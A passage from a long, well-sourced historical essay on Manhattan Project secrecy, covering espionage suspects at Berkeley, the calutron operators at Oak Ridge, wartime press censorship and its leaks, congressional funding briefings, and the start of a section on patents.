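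None of this is evidence that Oppenheimer or Chevalier passed secrets to anyone, and the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that Chevalier did. Its account of his punishment, in which the university dismissed him shortly after Oppenheimer named him, is doubtful. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, the source notes to a history by Gregg Herken, cite memos from October 1945 in which the university's president, Robert Sproul, was still discussing whether to promote Chevalier. Sproul thought Chevalier would never be a great scholar but worried that people would misinterpret a refusal, because Chevalier had made no secret of his communism.

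### Dismissed or drafted

Pash's inquiry at Berkeley had started from stronger evidence than Oppenheimer's friendships. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast had advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work. The member and other employees passed information to the party, which gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In April 1943 investigators found evidence that a senior official at the Soviet Embassy had recently given a West Coast party leader money for espionage.

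Steve Nelson, a local party official, had been befriending physicists with Communist leanings. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Steve Nelson*, in March 1943 he met one of them, Joseph Weinberg, who belonged to a close group of graduate students around Oppenheimer. The FBI recorded Weinberg discussing details of an atomic bomb and Berkeley's work on it. The museum describes the recording as illegal.

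The recording exposed Weinberg but made him hard to prosecute. According to the FBI's explanation, quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten*, nobody charged him or Nelson with espionage because the only evidence apparently came from microphones and other surveillance at Nelson's home. A wartime trial would also have risked revealing the secret.

The authorities found other ways to remove people. The laboratory dismissed the employees whom Pash's agents had identified, and the Army drafted them when it could. It then gave them posts where they had no access to secrets and it could observe them regularly.

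Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz was 21 when the Army drafted him in 1943. He had finished his physics degree in Oklahoma at 18, joined Oppenheimer's circle at Berkeley, and helped organise the union that later featured in the Chevalier affair. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the CIC made sure he was called up. Lawrence and Oppenheimer both tried to get him a deferment so he could stay on war work, but failed (Mullet, 2001, *G. Rossi Lomanitz*, oral history interview). Elsewhere, the District was asking the draft authorities not to call up its key people.

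Oppenheimer's support for Lomanitz is hard to explain from the wartime transcripts. In August 1943 he told Pash that Lomanitz had given out information about the project, and in September he told Lansdale that he knew Lomanitz was a Communist. Yet in October he still supported Lomanitz's wish to come back. He was in effect asking the Army to accept a known risk for the sake of the work, as Groves had just done for him, although Lomanitz, a graduate student, was much easier to replace than the director of Los Alamos.

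Others from the group never got clearances. Oppenheimer insisted on having Weinberg on the project, but the security officers refused, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. They also turned down David Bohm and Bernard Peters, who had joined the same union as Lomanitz. The project found Bohm's doctoral research useful and classified it, so he could not write up his own results without a clearance. Oppenheimer had to assure the university that Bohm had done enough to earn his degree, according to the museum.

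The evidence against these men varied. Weinberg had talked about the bomb to a party official while the FBI was listening, whereas the museum's account of why Bohm and Peters could not get clearances mentions only their union and party activity. Security officers could refuse a clearance or have a man drafted without bringing a charge, so no court tested the evidence behind these decisions. After the war, the House Un-American Activities Committee investigated the group. Lomanitz and Bohm were tried for contempt of Congress and acquitted. Universities still blacklisted Lomanitz, and Bohm left the country in 1951.

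The District dealt with later cases in the same way. In 1944, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, a key scientist at the Radiation Laboratory met Soviet consular officials and told them about the reactor process, some of the chemistry and the newly arrived British scientists. The CIC had him discharged immediately. That April, the FBI uncovered a Soviet agent in Chicago, a trained engineer who had obtained considerable technical information through employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory. The laboratory dismissed the suspects. The Army called up one of them, a reserve officer, and sent him to northern Canada. The CIC then discovered that he had taken highly classified material with him. Security officials had it confiscated from his baggage, and the Army moved him to the Pacific, where he would have no chance to pass on what he knew.

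Dismissing a spy stopped him from learning more, but he still knew what he had already learned. Drafting him let the Army decide where he lived and whom he met, at least until the war ended.

### Whom the checks missed

The Berkeley suspects were relatively easy to find. They belonged to the Communist Party or moved in its circles, several had joined a union that security officers distrusted, and at least one talked to an official whose home the FBI was bugging. Even so, the strongest evidence against Weinberg came from watching Nelson. A background check might have shown that Weinberg was a Communist, but not that he was discussing the bomb.

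Known Communist associations were also a poor guide to who would spy. Oppenheimer had a long record of them, and no reliable evidence has emerged that he gave secrets away. If the District had rejected everyone with Communist friends and relatives, it would have lost him without stopping the most damaging spies at Los Alamos. They included Klaus Fuchs, whom the project accepted because the British vouched for him; Theodore Hall, recruited from Harvard at 18 with very little past to investigate; and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant. The CIC did not learn of the espionage at Los Alamos until late summer 1945, after the war had ended.

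The District's security officers believed they were doing well. Their investigations turned up about a hundred instances of possible espionage, and according to a page of the District's history that Aftergood quotes, prompt action each time had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". But the officers could count only the attempts they detected, and they tended to look hardest at people with suspicious records, so a spy with a clean file would not have appeared in their count.

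## What did workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford know?

The scientists whose files worried Pash were a tiny part of the project's workforce. Most workers poured concrete, welded pipes, typed or watched gauges at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The District could not investigate all of them closely, so it protected the secret mainly by telling them very little.

Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. This figure excludes everyone who had already quit or had not yet been hired. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 of them came before the war ended. Both numbers are rough because he read the larger one off a graph, calculated the smaller one from an assumed turnover rate, and counted anyone hired twice as two hires. Official totals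 also vary, from more than 500,000 in the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* to well over 600,000 in its *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

Oak Ridge was the larger site. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* (Part 3, recorded in 1965), Nichols said its population peaked at about 75,000, including families, and another 40,000 people travelled in and out each day. Hanford employed 51,000 people at its peak in 1944, according to a count quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Manhattan Project*.

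The evidence for how many of them knew the purpose is much weaker. Nichols said that "only the key people knew what we were doing". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also says that only project officials and top scientists knew. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and generally didn't know exactly what their plant made. None of these sources gives a number, and one would have been very hard to collect, since asking workers whether they knew about the bomb would have revealed it to them. The claim that almost nobody knew therefore rests on what officials intended and what workers later remembered. That evidence could easily miss people who guessed correctly and kept quiet.

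### The women who ran the calutrons

Y-12 separated uranium in 1,152 machines called calutrons. Each was a U-shaped vacuum tank in which a magnetic field steered the lighter uranium-235 into its own collector. The atoms' path also depended on the voltage that accelerated them. The two isotopes differ in mass by only about 1.3 percent, and if the voltage fell by that much, uranium-238 would land in the uranium-235 collector. Someone therefore had to keep the voltage steady for as long as each machine ran.

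At Oak Ridge, young women used panels of meters and knobs to control the machines that enriched uranium. Kenneth Nichols said in a 1965 interview that if a needle moved a certain distance to the right, the operator turned a knob by a certain amount. The meters showed her whether the machine was running steadily, but not that it was processing uranium for a bomb.

About 10,000 women did this work, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. The figure probably covers everyone who ever held the job, since one woman per machine on each of three or four shifts would make a workforce of only 3,500 to 4,600.

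*General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2025) reports that Nichols had feared Y-12 would need "hundreds or even thousands of PhDs". Tennessee Eastman, which operated the plant, avoided this by teaching each woman a specific operation. Nichols believed the women's average schooling was below eighth grade, but the Department of Energy describes many of them as just out of high school.

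Much of our knowledge of the operators comes from recollections gathered long after the war. One former operator, Gladys Owens, came forward after recognising herself in a photograph by Ed Westcott, the site's official photographer. The Oak Ridge historian Steve Stow then coined the term "calutron girls" in 2004, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL, 2023). The journalist Denise Kiernan told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that she was led to write *The Girls of Atomic City* by a photograph with a caption about women enriching uranium without knowing it.

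Ruth Huddleston was working in a hosiery mill when she heard about jobs at Y-12 in 1944. In Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, she recalled that during a week of training, her employer told her not to discuss the work with family or friends and said all she needed to know was that she was helping to end the war. According to Explore Oak Ridge's *Who Were the Calutron Girls of Oak Ridge*, Owens recalled a manager telling her group that he could train them but "cannot tell you what you are doing", and that God should have mercy on them if the enemy got there first.

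### The cover story

Nichols remembered the training differently. He said Tennessee Eastman's operators received a false account of the plant as a formal lesson, marked as classified so that they would take it for the real secret. He said there were several such stories, including one in which Y-12 was making a gasoline catalyst that would extend the range of bombers.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials gave employees at the electromagnetic plant a "plausible but inaccurate and misleading explanation" of the process and the product, and warned them that it was only to help them do their jobs. But the National Park Service writes that administrators gave the women no clue about their work, and Owens remembered a manager openly refusing to explain it.

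Both accounts could be true of different groups, since Y-12 also employed chemists, maintenance crews and supervisors, who had more reason to wonder about the process. Some operators may also have heard the gasoline story and forgotten it once they learned the truth. There is good evidence that officials prepared false explanations, but it does not show how many operators heard one.

Telling people a false secret had some advantages over telling them nothing. People who thought they knew the answer had less reason to keep asking, and if one of them talked, the listener would learn nothing useful. But the District was also lying to people about the secret it asked them to keep.

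### The contest with Lawrence's scientists

The best-known story about the operators is that they beat a team of scientists at running the calutrons. It appears to come from Nichols.

In Nichols's 1965 account, Lawrence brought about twenty people from Berkeley to start up each new unit. They ran it until they had learned how to operate it, then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman. After several handovers, Nichols told Lawrence that the women's units were producing more than the scientists' units. Lawrence thought he was crazy, checked the figures, and said his people weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more. Nichols thought this was because an operator turned the knob as instructed and went "back to her knitting", while a PhD started wondering why the needle had moved.

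In a fuller recollection quoted by ANS Nuclear Cafe, Nichols calls this a "little contest" and says that the women won because they were "trained like soldiers" and that the result raised morale among Tennessee Eastman's workers and supervisors. Later retellings changed the details. The Department of Energy says Oak Ridge proved the women's superiority in a contest, the online article *Calutron Girls* says the contest lasted a week, and the Tennessee Encyclopedia places the scientists at Berkeley. None of them adds production figures or a second witness.

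Something like it probably happened, since constant fiddling would have disturbed a machine that needed steady settings. But Nichols's first comparison was unfair to the scientists, who were running new units with unknown faults while the women ran units that already worked. His second was better, because by then Lawrence's people were trying to win, but he did not say how long it lasted or how much they lost by.

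Groves would have agreed with this lesson, since he also credited compartmentalization with making people "stick to their knitting". His view was reasonable for routine operation, but the operators had instructions to follow only because Lawrence's team had first investigated why the needles moved.

### Pledges, posters and people who disappeared

Every District worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Billboards reminded them of it with a list of what they saw, did and heard, ending "when you leave here, let it stay here!" Huddleston's memory of her training instructions closely resembles the billboard's wording, so she may have merged the two over seventy years.

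Managers borrowed the security officers' appeals to patriotism to get people to turn up for work. The District's history of its personnel describes "presenteeism" contests, company newspapers, billboards and film trailers.

The undercover agents in the plants were the District's own CIC men, not workers recruited to inform on their friends, though coworkers could not have told the difference. District representatives also attended meetings of unions and other groups and, with the groups' permission, reviewed some of their official communications. Nichols said that Oak Ridge, unlike Los Alamos, did not censor private letters.

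Several calutron operators remembered co-workers who suddenly vanished, often, they believed, for being too inquisitive. Judging by the personnel figures, many of these departures may have had more ordinary causes. Wellerstein reports that the operating plants at Oak Ridge lost an average of 6.6 percent of their staff each month, and that a little over 40 percent of those who left had been fired. At that turnover rate, a room of thirty women would have lost about two every month. According to the District's history, chronic absenteeism was the biggest single cause of dismissal.

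Some people surely lost their jobs for talking, and a manager could have recorded a different reason for the dismissal. But the usual response to a leak was a reprimand. The women who stayed could not find out why a colleague had left, because asking would have been risky. This probably made the rule against talking more frightening than the number of dismissals alone would have.

### Why so many people quit

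Construction workers left even faster than operators. Wellerstein gives average monthly turnover of 17 percent at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Hanford, where three people resigned for every one the contractor discharged. Those who resigned from Hanford construction gave these reasons:

| Reason for resigning | Share |
|---|---|
| Own illness | 26% |
| Moving elsewhere | 19% |
| Another job | 14% |
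| Working conditions | 13% |
| Illness in the family | 13% |
| Living conditions | 7% |
| Military service | 6% |
| Wages | 2% |

Secrecy is not on the list, but it affected turnover indirectly. According to the District's personnel history, this was the most urgent programme in the country, yet security ruled out telling workers how much their work mattered, which was the obvious way to keep them on the job. Unlike a shipyard welder, who could see the ship he was working on, a welder at Oak Ridge had to take his foreman's word that the pipes were important.

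Life at the sites was often bleak. Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor at Hanford, described drunkenness, depression and nervous breakdowns in a 1986 interview, which a reader quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's article. He said living behind barbed wire, with even some husbands and wives separated, was "almost like being in prison". At Oak Ridge, managers housed most Black workers in crude huts and did not let Black families live together, according to ORNL. The Army built cinemas, dance halls and bowling alleys at both sites to keep people from leaving. When inspectors found nails driven through power cables at the gas plant, they suspected disgruntled employees rather than enemy agents.

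With so little information, workers drew conclusions from whatever they could see. In the spring of 1945, they noticed new ramps in several Oak Ridge plants, and many decided that President Roosevelt was coming in his wheelchair. The ramps were for the elderly Stimson, whom Nichols drove into the buildings.

### DuPont at Hanford

DuPont had its own reasons to be careful at Hanford. Nichols said that critics had called the company a munitions maker after the First World War and that it had been investigated, so it wanted copies of the Army's legal authority in its files. DuPont filled many of the top technical and supervisory posts with people from its other divisions. This limited how many outsiders had to learn about the plant, although the company may have chosen them simply because it trusted its own engineers.

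Hiding the Hanford plant's purpose from its neighbours caused more trouble. In the spring of 1943, local people resented the Army for taking their land, and DuPont's search for housing for thousands of workers made the resentment worse. Local officials and newspapers helped spread rumours about the company, which could not defend itself by explaining what it was building. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army's area engineer, and his staff went to meetings of local service clubs to correct false stories about DuPont, presumably without revealing the plant's purpose.

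Pay seems to have done more than speeches to keep construction workers on the job. On 1 August 1943, DuPont cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. More steamfitters and electricians began leaving because they were earning less overtime. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which turnover fell and recruitment improved.

### Could workers consent to the risks?

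Civilians took these jobs voluntarily. The pay was good, and Chew (2013), in *Adventurous, Patriotic 'Girls of Atomic City' Traveled South for Nuclear Jobs*, also mentions the promise that the work would end the war sooner. But these workers accepted the jobs without knowing what the work was. When Bill Wilcox asked in his interview for a job at Oak Ridge, he was told only that it was secret.

For most people, the main dangers were familiar. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project* counts 62 deaths at Hanford and Oak Ridge from 1943 to 1945, 54 of them among construction employees. Another 3,879 workers suffered disabling injuries. A carpenter could judge the danger of a scaffold or a cement truck without knowing what the building was for.

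An honest explanation of the dangers from radiation and toxic chemicals could reveal what material a plant handled. Supervisors could protect workers without telling them why, and someone who believed that Y-12 made a gasoline catalyst could still follow a safety rule. But that person could not decide whether the wages were worth the risk of handling uranium, let alone the risk of an accidental chain reaction.

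Wynona Arrington Butler, a former operator, remembered wearing a dosimeter, a device about the size of a fountain pen that measures radiation. According to *Calutron Girls*, she said staff checked the readings each day as workers left the plant. She may have learned the device's purpose later, but if someone explained it to her at the time, she knew more about Y-12 than the secrecy rules suggest. Her memory is some evidence of monitoring, but it doesn't establish what protection other operators had or what anyone told them about the readings.

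Secrecy also weakened the usual ways of complaining. Federal labour hearings were public, so the authorities put off union elections at the plants, and the District set up its own grievance procedure. The District also investigated whether its contractors were subject to federal wage law. Workers could still quit, but anyone who left while the employer needed them could be refused a certificate of availability. Without one, they were in principle barred from another job for sixty days.

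### 6 August 1945

By the summer of 1945, Y-12 had produced enough uranium-235 for one bomb. Huddleston was at work when she heard the announcement about Hiroshima. In an interview with the museum's oral history project, which the National Park Service quotes, she said she was glad at first because the war would end and her boyfriend would come home. Then she heard how many people had died and realised that she had helped to make the weapon. "I still don't like the idea," she said, though she also thought somebody had to do it.

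Owens left Y-12 that month, after eight months of watching meters. When she returned in 2004 to tell her story, she was still hesitant to talk about the work, according to *The Calutron Girls*, an account of her visit.

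## How were the press, Congress and the public kept from finding out?

The Manhattan District relied on a voluntary censorship system to keep the project out of print, because it could not dismiss newspaper editors as it could workers who talked. The Office of Censorship ran this system for the whole American press.

Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor and put Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge. Price's staff had compulsory powers over letters, cables and telephone calls that crossed the border. Inside the country they relied on the Code of Wartime Practices, a few pages listing subjects journalists should avoid, such as troop departures and secret weapons. The office's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) told station managers that it was vital to their work "as a voluntary censor".

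The code carried no fines. Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory*, a history of the office based largely on its own records, describes how Price could do little to offenders except publicise what they had done. Most editors supported the war and knew that the alternative was compulsory censorship. They also wanted to be sure that if they held back a story, their competitors would too. Sweeney writes that journalists broke the code thousands of times through ignorance or misunderstanding, but only one, a broadcaster, did so deliberately after understanding it.

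The code had one large exception, which let journalists publish a restricted item if an "appropriate authority" released it. Several of the atomic leaks came from officials.

### The note of 28 June 1943

In February 1943 Bush proposed bringing atomic research under the code. Groves and General Strong, the head of Army intelligence, had serious reservations, and Strong thought the arrangement "might be more detrimental than otherwise". Their later objections suggest they were worried that Price would reveal there was a secret by asking editors to keep quiet about atomic energy, and that he could not punish anyone who ignored him.

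Local newspapers soon forced the Army to act by reporting construction contracts near Oak Ridge and near Pasco, the town closest to Hanford. On 30 March, Lieutenant Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, an Army engineer, told the Office of Censorship about the project for the first time. The next day he asked for a complete news blackout.

Nathaniel Howard, a former Cleveland editor who headed the office's Press Division, replied that this was impossible. Much of the published information came from public records, and nobody could hide building sites that employed thousands of people. He also thought a ban would make reporters curious. When the armed services tried to suppress all news of radar, journalists concluded that anything the government worked so hard to hide must be a good story.

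Howard suggested sending editors in Tennessee and Washington State a confidential note to remind them of the code's clause on secret weapons. Groves objected that Howard's draft revealed "entirely too much", since an editor in Pasco would have known at once which factory it meant. In June they settled on a note to editors across the country that named the subject but not the places, which meant that far more people learned what the government was working on.

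A British mistake may have hurried them. In April the Ministry of Information in London revealed that saboteurs had blown up a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. *The New York Times* then ran an article on heavy water as a possible Nazi weapon. *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), a New York Review of Science Fiction article on wartime atomic fiction, treats this slip as the immediate cause of the note, while Sweeney gives more weight to Howard's persistence.

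On 28 June Price sent the note to about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station. He asked them to publish nothing about war experiments involving atomic energy, atom smashing or fission, or about the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water, high-voltage discharge equipment and cyclotrons. He also listed some elements to avoid: polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium.

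Most of these elements were decoys. When Howard told Strong how many people would see the note, Strong whistled through his teeth and suggested hiding uranium among harmless elements, which Howard thought was "a swell idea". The National Counterintelligence Center's account has "plutonium" where the other two have "polonium". This is almost certainly a copying error, since the District avoided even writing the word plutonium.

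The decoy elements on the list offered little protection, because the same note mentioned fission, and anyone who had followed prewar physics knew which element mattered. A German agent who obtained a copy would have learned that the American government cared a great deal about the military use of atomic energy, but not whether it had a factory or only a few worried scientists.

Most recipients did not understand the note. It had "sounded like Greek", according to a trade magazine for editors in August 1945. The AP was one of the few organisations to ask what the note was about. After some prodding, William Steven of the Press Division told an AP staff member that the War and Navy Departments were working on certain things, and that the AP would surely hear if they came into use.

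An attentive reader could also have noticed the newspapers' silence about atomic research. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction, the phrase "uranium atom" all but disappeared from *The New York Times* between Pearl Harbor and 1944, and the paper mentioned a racehorse called Atom Smasher more often than real atom smashers. Even earlier, in August 1941, John O'Neill, president of the National Association of Science Writers, publicly protested government censorship of uranium-235 and said that no scientist dared discuss his work. The thriller writer Albert Leffingwell used that complaint in *The Last Secret*, a novel published in early 1944 about a race with the Nazis to release atomic energy.

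### Watching the papers

The District's security staff, including several members of the Women's Army Corps, had started by skimming a few leading newspapers and periodicals and gradually expanded to about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They looked for classified facts, for anything that drew attention to the project, and for details that might help an enemy agent work out its purpose. But they were reading fewer than 3 percent of the newspapers that had received Price's note, and they saw stories only after publication.

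Near Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Office of Censorship persuaded Groves to allow some local news. At Hanford, the Army had taken land from many families, some of whom had gone to court. Everyone in the district knew, so it would have looked very odd if the local newspaper never mentioned it. The papers could report the evictions as long as they did not discuss what the land was for or connect the site with other parts of the project.

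Groves also had District representatives visit local editors and radio operators to ask for their help. In an account from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Colonel Matthias, the Army's engineer at Hanford, recalled promising the newspapers there that, in return, he would tell them when the story broke. He said he kept the promise on the day of the first bomb.

The District tried to keep Los Alamos, an isolated site under military administration, out of the press altogether, and from late 1943 it censored residents' mail.

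### The leaks of 1943 and 1944

Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the Truman Committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The Senate committee, led by Harry Truman, looked into waste in war contracts. A Spokane paper ran the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up. The Office of Censorship had it withdrawn before it spread widely, and the War Department traced the source.

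In December Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, who ran the military draft in Tennessee, issued a statement about a new appeal board. He mentioned that its area included the Clinton Engineer Works, which was secretly producing "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". The AP sent this out on its wire. The censors found out 59 minutes later, when a Knoxville newspaper called to ask if it could print the story. They contacted Lansdale, who got Frazier to withdraw his consent, and the AP asked its subscribers not to publish. Some afternoon papers were already printing, but most removed the item at considerable cost.

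The code worked here because a local editor stopped to ask. But Frazier was a general making an official statement, so another editor could reasonably have taken him for an appropriate authority.

On 13 March 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published "Forbidden City" before anyone could stop it. Its columnist John Raper had written the article after a holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it in full. Raper named Los Alamos, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and identified the man in charge as Oppenheimer, "the Second Einstein". He repeated local guesses that the laboratory was developing poison gas, explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. He had also heard that no mechanic there could finish a piece of work before passing it to someone else, which exaggerated the compartmentalization and made the place sound more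 important.

Raper got a good deal wrong in his article. He placed Los Alamos on the wrong side of Santa Fe and claimed that almost nobody could leave. Wellerstein still considers the article the worst of the press leaks, because it would have given a spy a location, a rough size, reports of explosions and the name of a theoretical physicist.

Ashbridge, who by then commanded the Army post at Los Alamos, wanted the paper to lose certain privileges. But the laboratory's security chief thought nobody could have prevented the leak. Thousands of local people had worked on the site, its staff shopped in Santa Fe, and Raper could have found Oppenheimer's career in *Who's Who*. Groves blocked any follow-up stories, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from running an article on atom smashing on the West Coast. Groves also had Raper investigated and considered having him drafted and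 sent to the Pacific, until he learned Raper was in his sixties.

A radio broadcast by Arthur Hale was arguably worse, since Raper had not mentioned atoms. Hale told about two million listeners on the Mutual network that the Army would split the atom and soon have a weapon, and he mentioned Pasco. Nobody had shown him the code, and the agency that prepared his script had not checked it. The Army wanted to put its own censors in every radio station. The Office of Censorship persuaded it not to and asked for all recordings of the programme to be destroyed.

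Even people who knew the rules well could misjudge them. The *Minneapolis Morning Tribune* reported new controls on the sale of uranium and added that all known explosives were "popgun affairs" compared with atomic energy. Its managing editor, William Steven, who had fended off the AP's questions about the note, argued that the War Production Board counted as an appropriate authority and had announced the controls itself. Groves visited the paper's owner to make sure it did not happen again.

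The wording of the note also left a gap. It covered only "war experiments", so the radio censors approved a Westinghouse script about the peaceful uses of atomic energy that described a five-storey atom smasher in Pittsburgh. This alarmed their colleagues in the Press Division, because the machine was an excellent target for a saboteur. Price then told his staff to be "most cautious" with any mention of the subject.

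### "Deadline" and other fiction

"Deadline", a short story by Cleve Cartmill in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, alarmed security officers even though Cartmill had no access to secrets. In August 1943 he had proposed a story about a "super-bomb" to the magazine's editor, John Campbell, who had studied at MIT. Campbell replied that researchers were already separating uranium-235, and explained over several letters how a bomb might work. In the finished story, an agent of the "Seilla" lands behind the lines of the "Sixa" (Allies and Axis spelled backwards) to destroy their atomic bomb, and explains the technology at length.

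On 8 March an Army counterintelligence agent arrived unannounced at Campbell's office. Other agents noted the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and got his postman to question him about the story. Cartmill first said he had relied on his own general knowledge, but in May he handed over Campbell's letters. Two of Campbell's acquaintances, one an engineer at Bell Labs, told investigators that the story contained only public information.

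Lieutenant Colonel Parsons, the District's security chief, consulted technical experts at Oak Ridge. He accepted that the facts might be public but objected to having them all in one place, alongside an open discussion of steps the project was taking in secret. Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censorship rules, and he published no more stories of atomic war for about a year.

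Parsons reasoned as the District did when it split up orders for raw materials. That reasoning is weaker for published physics. A German physicist could have assembled those facts himself, but he lacked evidence that the Americans were acting on them. A visible attempt to suppress the story might have given him that evidence.

The District's officers also asked libraries to remove an article on atomic energy, published before Pearl Harbor, from their shelves. In 1943, according to FAS, they investigated several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

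Lansdale was more relaxed in April 1945, when a newspaper comic strip showed Superman in front of a cyclotron. He wrote that the strip posed no great danger and might even make people take the machine less seriously. *Newsweek* later reported that the censors had asked the publishers to drop the subject, though according to the New York Review of Science Fiction, the strips probably could not have been replaced so quickly.

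The government held back only one atomic story, Philip Wylie's "The Paradise Crater", which the editor of *Blue Book* magazine had submitted for clearance in 1945. Officials objected, and it did not appear until after the war. A later account claims that Army intelligence also put Wylie under house arrest, but this seems to rest on a single book from 1963.

### How well the press kept quiet

In September 1944 Groves's office sent the censors a list of published references to the project and related subjects, 77 of which had appeared since Price's note. Jack Lockhart, the head of the Press Division, replied that journalists had passed up thousands of other chances to mention them. Seventy-seven references in 15 months was very few for some 13,000 newspapers, but one revealing reference would have been enough for a spy. Wellerstein finds no sign that Germany or Japan used the *Cleveland Press*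 article, and attributes the project's concealment partly to luck.

Keeping the bomb out of print did not stop journalists from learning about it. The columnist Drew Pearson knew about it many months before the first test but never published what he knew. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts the Office of Censorship director's claim that the bomb was the "best-kept single secret of the war" with Wellerstein's view that it was something of an open secret in Washington.

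The District prepared cover stories for the first test, in July 1945. According to Sweeney, Price had warned a District official that no censor could hide the news if the bomb blew a corner off the country. Groves had William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter whom he had hired as the project's historian, write four press releases in advance. They described outcomes ranging from a loud explosion that did no damage to a disaster that killed many people, including Laurence. After the test, the Army released a statement blaming the blast on an exploding ammunition dump.

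Reporters in New Mexico interviewed witnesses anyway. Lansdale wanted to suppress their stories, but the censors persuaded him that this would only attract attention to what looked like an ordinary accident. The stories ran throughout New Mexico, but newspapers on the East Coast ignored them.

After Hiroshima, the Army and the White House asked Price whether journalists could keep censoring themselves about the bomb after his office closed. He rejected the idea because he thought censorship had begun to do more harm than good, and he shut the office down the day after Japan surrendered.

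### Money without explanation

Congress had to vote the project's money, so the War Department could not leave its members out entirely. At first the department drew on funds that Congress had already approved for the Corps of Engineers, and later also on the budget heading "Expediting Production". In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy Robert Patterson (1945) called getting the funds while protecting the secret "a constant problem". He explained that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" in secret sessions of a House subcommittee.

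By early 1944 the project needed too much money to fund without informing congressional leaders. The project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February Stimson, Bush and Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of the bomb, and Marshall explained its place in Allied strategy. The three congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without disclosing its purpose.

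In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior members of the subcommittee on military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. That brought the number briefed to seven of Congress's 531 members. Most of the others accepted their leaders' word that the work was secret and essential. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a congressional reporter compares Rayburn's Congress with today's, in which members complain that their leaders shut them out of legislation.

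In late 1943, War Department officials talked Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, out of visiting Oak Ridge. On 24 February 1945 he told Patterson that he had heard rumours of extravagance and waste and wanted more information before he approved the next year's money. This time he insisted on seeing the plants. Stimson enlisted John Taber, another member of the committee, and together they persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House. In return they promised him a visit to some of the project's "outside installations".

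The War Department had good reason to fear a debate on the House floor. Engel would have asked in public what several hundred million dollars had bought, and foreign governments could have read the answer in the Congressional Record. The news item about the Truman Committee had already shown that newspapers could learn of an inquiry before it began.

This is an argument against open debate, but it does not justify telling so few people so late. The project's leaders did not fully brief anyone in Congress until the plants were well under construction, and the National Counterintelligence Center reports no leak from the seven they told. They could probably have trusted a small committee a year earlier. Engel's question was also about waste, which a cleared auditor could have investigated without learning how to build a bomb. Instead, only the people who spent the money could judge whether they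 had spent it well. FAS counts hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress among the practices that later secret programmes took from the Manhattan Project.

Engel's demand convinced Stimson and Groves that other members would soon follow. They decided to show the plants to a chosen group from each house, and on 10 April they went to Oak Ridge to prepare. Roosevelt died two days later. His successor, Truman, whose own committee had reportedly been about to investigate Hanford, approved the plan.

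In May, Groves and Nichols spent two days showing Engel, Taber and three other members of the House Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge. The members went home satisfied that the government had spent the money well, and ready to support the next budget. They could see that the factories were real and running, but they would have had much more trouble judging in two days whether the project had needed so many methods of enrichment or how much it had wasted. By then most of the money was gone. No senators inspected the plants until after Japan's surrender, when a group toured Hanford.

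## Why did a secret project file thousands of patent documents?

While Groves was deciding which members of Congress could visit Oak Ridge, patent lawyers working for him were filing detailed descriptions of its machinery at the US Patent Office. By the end of 1946, they had approved about 2,100 inventions for patent applications, including the reactor, the calutron and parts of the bomb itself.

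It was odd for a secret project to file patent documents, because a patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* quotes the legal requirement that an application describe the invention in "full, clear, concise and exact terms", so that anyone skilled in the field could reproduce it. The need-to-know rule was meant to stop anyone from collecting that much information.

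### The French applications

Patent secrecy on the project began with applications from outside it. In 1939 the French physicists Frédéric Joliot and Hans von Halban applied for patents on a nuclear reactor and on ways to control one. On 7 March 1942 Bush wrote to Conway Coe, the US Commissioner of Patents, about the American versions of these applications, which he said belonged to "a special field of some difficulty".

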